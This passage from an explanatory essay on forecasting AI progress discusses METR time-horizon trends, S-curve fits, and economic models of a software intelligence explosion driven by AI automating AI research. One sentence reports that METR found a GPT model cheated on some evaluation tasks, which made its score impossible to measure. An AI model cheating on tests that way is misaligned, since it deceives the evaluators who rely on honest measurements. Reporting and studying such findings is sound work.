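Changing the tasks accounts for part of this speed-up. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

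METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. His article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information.

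The choice of rate matters more the further ahead one looks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR put its time horizon at 320 minutes. Starting from there, the three rates give these forecasts:

| Doubling time | Years fitted | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019–2025 | 19 hours | 71 hours | 256 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 37 hours | 254 hours | 1,750 hours |
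| 89 days | since 2024 | 92 hours | 1,570 hours | 27,000 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the three-year forecasts come to about six weeks, ten months and 13 years of work. All three rates are reasonable readings of the same release.

Errors in the starting point affect the forecast much less. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the time horizons, and the slope of the trend stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by about five months at 131 days per doubling.

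An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

### How the forecasts have done

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Extending that trend to November 2026 would have given a forecast of about nine hours. The actual figure is a working week, some four times higher, though the comparison is rough because METR had since changed its tasks. Growth stayed at least exponential, as the forecast assumed, but the doubling time got shorter.

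In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the same trend to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and by November the figure was close to 40.

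Reasoning about causes had misled people in the other direction the year before. Some had argued that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast because companies were spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back on these arguments in August 2025. If they had been right, time horizons might have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5, which had just come out, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

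So extrapolation has predicted the type of curve fairly well but the rate poorly. Of the three rates in the table, the middle one came closest to the working week that METR's update reported a year later. The long-run rate gives about half that figure, and the most recent rate gives more than twice that figure. Nobody had a good reason in November 2025 to pick the middle rate. A forecaster who fits only recent years will notice a change of pace sooner but has fewer models to fit, and the new suite's estimates covered only 11 leading models.

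### Reading the trend as an S-curve

Ge and colleagues argued for a plateau in a preprint dated 9 February 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation says that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the day it appeared, that both stayed on the exponential, and that they "effectively" debunked the preprint in real time. METR published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February.

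The preprint contains two models, and the new results affect them differently. One is a single S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's time horizon estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the ceiling had to be between about three and five hours. The single S-curve was wrong, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above that range.

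Ge and colleagues' curve had fitted the earlier data very well, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, though their preprint warns that the two errors are not fairly comparable. They fitted the curve to time horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithms of time horizons. In minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour time horizon counts for more than a 100% error on GPT-4's five minutes. The recent models therefore determined almost the whole shape of the curve, and over a short enough stretch an exponential and the steep middle of an S-curve both look nearly straight.

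In the other model, the separate curves for the base model and its reasoning inflect in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off, so the February releases were too early to test the predicted plateau. November's figures are a fairer test, and they count against this version too, because they show a time horizon of about a working week that is still rising.

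Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting to level off later than the one before, can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. If AI progress works like this, anyone who extends the trend is assuming that a new technique will arrive whenever an old one stops producing gains. METR objects to fitting an S-curve before any slowdown has appeared, because small differences in the early data then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

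### Tasks too long for the test

Finding the 50% point requires tasks that an AI fails at. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in the January update, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take that long. Timing people over several days is also expensive. METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

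METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its tasks. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and judged the model's ability partly from other benchmarks and partly from the long-term trend. That may have been the most sensible estimate available, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't be used to test the trend.

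Longer tasks do not fully solve the problem, because human time is only a stand-in for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why the roughly steady relationship between human time and difficulty found elsewhere in the range should continue for tasks longer than the current ones. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A time horizon that doubles every year grows exponentially in hours but linearly in doublings, and neither is the true unit.

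METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program has to be able to score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR side from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but estimation error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would change a forecast's slope, whereas a constant gap would only delay the forecast.

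The November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because the success rate on this task was zero, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate from it.

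### Tasks AI cannot do yet

Writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, Ege Erdil warned against relying on extrapolation for tasks that AI can't do at all. Erdil recommended working out from first principles how hard those tasks are, and expected most of AI's future economic value to come from such tasks.

Erdil gives examples of forecasters who assumed that all later AI would resemble the AI of their day. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer must first write rules for every contingency. Deep learning made such rules unnecessary because the systems learn from examples. Economists then began to describe AI systems as "prediction machines". That description fit the programs of 2012 to 2019 that sorted images or forecast sales, but not the systems that soon followed, which could write and draw.

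The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years is a more detailed case. Erdil reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Language models could help with about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and using AI would be worth the cost in 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
2. AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by about 30%. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total saving is 15%.
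3. With a 15% saving, the same spending buys 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much, a gain of 17.6%.
4. The gain for the whole economy is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%.

Erdil thinks Acemoglu's estimate is reasonable for slightly better language models. But the figures in the first step describe AI as it was when economists measured it. If AI could help with 60% of tasks and were worth using in 80% of those, the same arithmetic would give 8.4%. Acemoglu's result is small mainly because he holds the share of tasks fixed.

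These examples count less against METR's method than they may appear to, because none of them extended a measured curve. Frey and Osborne were wrong about what kind of technology AI would be, and extending a trend in time horizons requires no assumption about that. METR's trend has continued through a major change of technique, when companies began training models to reason. Erdil's distinction still matters for takeoff, because AI would have to do both kinds of task to carry out AI research without people. The trend line already covers writing code but not devising a useful evaluation, so a forecaster who extends it has to guess when the abilities it leaves out will arrive.

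### An estimate from the brain

Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that human brains can do all these tasks. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. So 10²⁴ operations of training should be enough, given as much data as a person takes in and a good enough learning algorithm. The largest AI systems had passed that amount about two years before Erdil wrote, so on this argument they lacked the algorithm.

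Evolution found one, and physical limits imply that it used far less than 10⁴⁵ operations to do so. Erdil put the computing that people had spent on AI so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations. The amount needed to find the algorithm should then lie somewhere between that and 10⁴⁵, and Erdil gave each factor of ten in the range the same probability. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three more factors of ten. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of success is

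3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

To allow for errors in the model, Erdil halved this to a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, then argued that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The result depends much more on the upper end of the range than on the lower end. Starting the range at 10²⁶ lowers the 20% only to 16%. But 10⁴⁵ is a limit on what evolution could have used, and researchers who understand what they are looking for might need much less. If they needed at most 10³⁶, the same calculation would give 50%. The range covers 15 orders of magnitude mostly because so little is known about the search, and there is no evidence that each factor of ten within it is equally likely.

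The calculation's date also depends on a trend, because the thousandfold growth in computing is an extrapolation. Erdil's best-known precedent, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029, likewise combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with a trend, Moore's law. The brain argument is therefore good evidence that AI can learn tasks it currently fails at, and a reason not to put the probability of that at zero, but it is too imprecise to predict whether AI will learn them in three years or thirty.

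### When AI takes over the research

AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lucas's argument implies that a trend fitted to years of human research can't show how fast progress will be once AI does the research, but the trend can still help estimate when a takeoff would start. Suppose AI could take over most AI research once its time horizon reached a working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would have to double about twice. It would reach the threshold around July 2027 with a doubling time of 110 days, and at the end of 2027 with one of 196 days. *AI 2027* used the trend similarly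 to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers. The threshold is the weakest part of such a forecast, since an AI that can do a month of tidy, checkable work may still be unable to run a research project.

Forecasters can also use a trend as a baseline and look for departures from it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports one in OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from its own codebase. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Bigger training runs, better data and AI-assisted research could all produce such a change, so the change alone is not enough to identify its cause. METR's time horizons show nothing like a sevenfold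 speed-up over the same months.

A doubling in the pace of progress would be much harder to spot. If it lasted six months, it would add six months' worth of ordinary progress. With the time horizon normally doubling every 110 days, that would make it about three times as long as expected. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, so a threefold difference in one model's result could easily be noise. Results from several models would be clearer, but companies would be releasing those models while the takeoff was getting under way.

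## Writing the feedback loop as an equation

To include the feedback that past trends leave out, a forecaster has to specify how much a given improvement in AI speeds up further improvement. Philosophers described this link in words, and economists have since written it as an equation with a simple threshold.

### The growth assumption

The philosopher David Chalmers stated Good's argument more carefully in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). Its central premise is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 50 rounds, the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

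Chalmers noted that the gains might instead shrink with each generation and add up to very little. He thought this unlikely, because even small differences between people seem to greatly affect what they design. For example, Alan Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing of comparable importance.

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected that this gives very little support to such a strong assumption. The comparison with Turing covers one small step within the human range, but Chalmers's premise has to hold over many steps far beyond that range. Thorstad also expected returns to shrink because ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

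Thorstad is right that Chalmers's premise needs more support than Chalmers gave it. But an explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find, because each generation of AI also has more capacity to look for them. If the next improvement takes 18 times the effort and the workforce has grown 50-fold, progress is faster than before. The outcome depends on whether the effort required or the capacity for research grows faster, which is difficult to judge in prose.

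### Counting papers

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report uses a toy model to make the comparison. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

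Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The first still takes two months, but the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up in the second because the workforce doubles each time while the number of papers required rises by only half.

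### The standard model

The equation behind most models of the software feedback loop comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With a constant *δ* that sets the overall pace, it reads:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is software efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. *L* is the amount of research labour. The other two symbols describe how research works:

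- *λ* measures how much it helps to have more researchers at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make it only 1.68 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a fixed staff improves software by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, the percentage halves by the time software is four times as efficient.

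While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power available to run them. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*) when *C* is fixed. As software improves, the growth rate rises if *λ* is larger than *β* and falls if *λ* is smaller. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

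The same threshold applies to the *returns to software research*, *r* = *λ*/*β*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth explodes if *r* is above 1. Some papers instead use *r* for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both quantities equal 1 when *λ* = *β*, but they can differ otherwise. With *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, for example, *λ*/*β* is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.25, so a reader who puts one paper's *r* into the formula of a paper that defines it differently will get the wrong speed.

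The equation makes it easier to see what Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about. If every generation takes the same time to build, Chalmers's proportional gains produce exponential growth, which is the borderline case *r* = 1. If ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, *β* is above 0. An explosion is still possible as long as *β* is smaller than *λ*, so the disagreement depends on two numbers that researchers can try to measure.

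It also avoids a dispute over the term "recursive self-improvement". Ord's broad use of the term is common, but METR (2026) notes that others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth. People who define the term differently can still agree on whether *r* is above 1.

### Two worked cases

The time software takes to double depends on its growth rate, and each doubling of *A* multiplies that rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. With *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, this factor is 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84. With the values swapped it is 2^0.25, or about 1.19. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take this many months:

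| Doubling | *λ* = 0.75, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 10th | 1.3 | 6.0 | 28.5 |
| All ten | 31 | 60 | 148 |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. That takes two and a half years in the first case and more than 12 years in the last. In the first case, the equation also gives infinite efficiency after about 38 months. Real software has physical limits, so *r* must fall below 1 at some point as software approaches them.

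The start of an explosion would be hard to notice. In the first case, the second doubling takes five months instead of six, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. According to the paper, AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can also be rapid below the threshold. In Eth and Davidson's example of the latter, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year.

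The ratio of *λ* to *β*, *r*, determines whether progress accelerates, but how sudden an explosion would be depends on the difference between them. With *λ* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, *r* is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.84.

### Adding computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The simplest way to include this is to replace *L* in the equation with *L*^*α* × *E*^(1 − *α*), where *E* is the computing power for experiments and *α* is the relative importance of labour. If *E* is fixed, this multiplies *r* by *α*. With *α* = 0.5, *r* in the first case in the table falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and each doubling takes 9% longer than the last instead of less time.

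Davidson and Houlden use this version in their Forethought paper and add two things. One is the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, and that each system is as able as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast. With *λ* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking faster doesn't duplicate work, so it speeds up progress more, by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make software progress 15 times as fast. After looking at surveys and other evidence, Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 for this speed-up, with a median of 8.

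They also add a limit on how much software can improve after full automation, which they guess is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. They make *r* fall steadily to zero as software approaches that limit.

With Davidson and Houlden's median values, *r* starts at 1.2 and the second doubling takes about 97% as long as the first. The feedback is weak in this case, and most of the speed comes from the initial jump, which is an assumption of the model. A more dramatic acceleration requires both a high *r* and a distant ceiling. When Davidson and Houlden drew inputs at random from the ranges they thought plausible, about 20% of the runs produced more than ten years of progress in one year.

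### The ceiling from a fixed supply of chips

The formula *L*^*α* × *E*^(1 − *α*) assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists often use a more general formula, called *constant elasticity of substitution*, that drops this assumption. With equal weights on the two inputs, it gives the pace of software progress as

*Y* = (½ *E*^*ρ* + ½ *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

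The number *ρ* determines how easily one input can replace the other. The *elasticity of substitution* is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), so a *ρ* of −0.2 gives a *σ* of about 0.83. As *ρ* approaches 0, *σ* approaches 1 and the formula approaches the earlier one.

Let both inputs equal 1 today, so that *Y* is also 1, and keep *E* at 1 while *L* grows. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and its term disappears. What remains is

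*Y* = (½)^(1/*ρ*) = (½)^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32

for *ρ* = −0.2. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress 32-fold and no more. The table shows how quickly the ceiling takes effect:

| Increase in AI labour | *σ* = 1 (*ρ* = 0) | *σ* = 0.83 (*ρ* = −0.2) | *σ* = 0.71 (*ρ* = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
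| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Even the maximum pace would not last. Once more labour stops helping, ideas still get harder to find, so progress slows down.

Researchers at Epoch AI have used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They took an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If AI research were similar, an explosion would fizzle out before software had improved tenfold. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the records of four AI companies, but two versions of the formula gave divergent results.

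### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson wrote the Forethought note to explain why he finds the ceiling unconvincing. One of his objections is that economists estimate *σ* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Those estimates also come from adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

Another is that bottlenecks tend to weaken over time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them at first, but over the years it can reorganise to make use of them. Long-run estimates of *σ* are therefore closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That may be true of plans and code, but the systems would still have to test a new way of working by running experiments, and the chips limit how fast those run.

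Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability, so this input also grows during an explosion. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that their number stays fixed because the largest runs use whatever computing power there is. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. But a company that spends 100 times as much on its largest training run can run the same number of large experiments by also spending 100 times as much on them. The world total could therefore fall without any leading company running fewer, so this record doesn't settle whether the number of large experiments limits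 progress.

History is a bigger problem for the simplest version of the formula, which treats its two inputs alike. Since 2012, the computing power for experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold and research labour roughly 1,000-fold. If the inputs were in balance in 2012 and *ρ* is −0.4, labour is now such a bottleneck that doubling computing power would speed up research by less than 1%. AI companies would be unlikely to spend so much on chips if that were true. A sceptic can avoid this problem by counting large experiments instead of computing power, since their number has changed much less. That version of the ceiling is harder to refute, but it assumes that small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, and OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

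Finally, Davidson thinks the implied ceilings are too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. He concludes that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0. This comes close to assuming the answer, because the formula was supposed to predict the maximum speed-up. Davidson also admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

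Davidson says that within this range the value of *ρ* makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a threefold difference after only 1,000-fold growth. The choice of *ρ* matters more as AI labour grows further. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply the effective computing power behind AI by 100,000 within a year despite the bottleneck.

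### Smarter researchers, longer queues

The standard model describes what Ord calls a labour explosion. Eth and Davidson try to include smarter systems by counting an improvement in ability as one doubling of software if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This keeps the equation simple, but it assumes that enough ordinary researchers can always match a brilliant one. Cunningham and colleagues think too little is known about the returns to intelligence to write down the right formula. They propose measuring directly how much a small gain in AI ability speeds up research. This would show whether progress is accelerating now, but not whether it will keep accelerating.

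In the model, software also improves as soon as someone has an idea, but a new system may take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable system.

The lack of any limit on parallel work is a more serious gap. With *λ* = 0.75, a million times as many researchers make progress about 32,000 times as fast, so a doubling that took six months would take eight minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds such a result implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several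 rounds. Many AI experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a company can use at once. The limit rises as the company's tools for dividing and combining work improve. If it rises as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises more slowly still, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still considers a technological explosion probable once AI takes over research. But a historical *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one, and hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises.

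### Picking the low apples

A single number for software efficiency also does not show which improvements remain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research to people and robots picking apples from the same tree. The robots are cheap and quick but can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree.

Let *h* be the share of apples that the robots can reach, *x* the spending on people and *y* the spending on robots. If people find apples at rate *a* and robots at rate *b*, the share left on the tree is

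*h* × *e*^(−*ax* − *by*) + (1 − *h*) × *e*^(−*ax*)

The first term covers the low apples, which people and robots can both pick. The second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. As spending on robots grows, the first term shrinks to zero and the second stays the same.

Suppose the robots can reach 60% of the apples, and people alone would pick half of what remains each year. The robots quickly pick their 60%, which would have taken people about 16 months. After that, people still halve the remainder every year. Automation has moved progress forward by 16 months without changing its later rate, and running the robots again achieves nothing. In the standard model, the same robots would have raised the rate of progress permanently.

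Cunningham and Shetty collected evidence from early 2026 that AI systems were working in this way. In an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they made training about 11% faster, but Karpathy did not consider any of them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, two contributions from AI systems each saved about 1% of the time, while Muon, a training method invented by people, saved 21%. This evidence shows which improvements AI systems could find at the time. METR's longest time horizon has since more than tripled, and the model implies that more capable systems will find harder improvements.

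In a second version of the model, picking apples makes the next generation of robots taller. Growth is then self-sustaining if each extra centimetre of reach brings in enough apples to add more than another centimetre. In terms of time horizons, each doubling would have to improve AI research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. This is the same kind of threshold as *r* = 1, but it depends on how many apples hang at each height, so growth can speed up when the robots reach a height with many apples and stall when they reach one with few.

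Cunningham and colleagues show how a similar "growth spurt" could end. Suppose training an AI has two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. The loop may be strong enough to accelerate progress at first, but it weakens as the other process comes to use nearly all the computing power.

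The apple-picking model would be hard to test on overall progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look fairly smooth anyway, because companies release AI models often and people's discoveries create new low apples for the robots to pick.

### Feedback through the rest of the economy

The models so far hold hardware fixed, which leaves out other feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models a network of research sectors that help each other. For instance, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

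Two sectors can grow explosively together even if neither would alone. Suppose that making software 1% better speeds up software improvement by 0.8% and hardware improvement by 0.3%, and that making hardware 1% better speeds up hardware improvement by 0.8% and software improvement by 0.3%. Neither sector would explode alone, because 0.8 is below 1. If both improve by 1%, though, each speeds up by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%, which is enough for growth to keep accelerating. For larger networks, the equivalent of this 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of a table listing every such effect, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the condition in terms of money: growth is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

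Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. So an *r* below 1 for software alone would not rule out an explosion, since the other loops could compensate. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Forecasters therefore also have to estimate the speed of automation.

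## Estimating the numbers from past records

In the standard equation, an explosion depends on *r*, the returns to software research, and on *σ*, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Researchers have to infer both numbers from records of staff, wages, chips and published papers, and that requires further assumptions about how research works. So far, changing those assumptions has often changed the answer from "explosion" to "no explosion" for the same records.

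### One set of records, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu assembled yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all. They assumed that each company does its research as cheaply as it can, so that its response to prices shows how well one input replaces the other. When computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more computing power per employee. A company that can't will buy only a little more. In symbols,

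log(*K*/*H*) = constant + *σ* × log(*w*/*p*)

Here *K* is the computing power used for research, *H* the number of employees, *w* the wage and *p* the price of a unit of computing power. Computing power per employee rose steeply as the price of computing power fell, which gave a *σ* of 2.58. Because this is well above 1, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then changed how they measured computing power. As AI models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. The second version therefore counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest training runs. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

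The same records can give both answers, as a hypothetical company shows. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing power falls tenfold, and the company uses 1,000 times as much of it for both training and research while its staff grows fivefold. Computing power per employee has then risen 200-fold in response to the tenfold fall in price, so the elasticity is log 200 / log 10, or about 2.3.

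We can instead count experiments. A training run that is 1,000 times as large, at a tenth of the price per operation, costs 100 times as much. The company can run only as many of these larger experiments as it ran of the smaller ones before. It has five times as many employees, so it runs a fifth as many experiments per employee. A fivefold fall in response to a 100-fold rise in price gives log 5 / log 100, or 0.35.

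On either count, the company's spending on computing power has risen 20-fold relative to its spending on staff. If the input that matters is raw computing power, which got cheaper, this shift makes sense if computing power is a good substitute for staff. If the input that matters is large experiments, which got more expensive, the shift makes sense if the company can't do without them.

Another problem with the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so experiments per employee could change only through headcount. Headcount grew far less than training runs did, so experiments per employee would probably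 look unresponsive to price regardless of what the companies did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

There are also reasons to doubt the first estimate. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when the price of computing power is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold at 1. Also, if raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the slope, but the slope fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is evidence against the first version, but it doesn't establish the second, because both may leave out something important.

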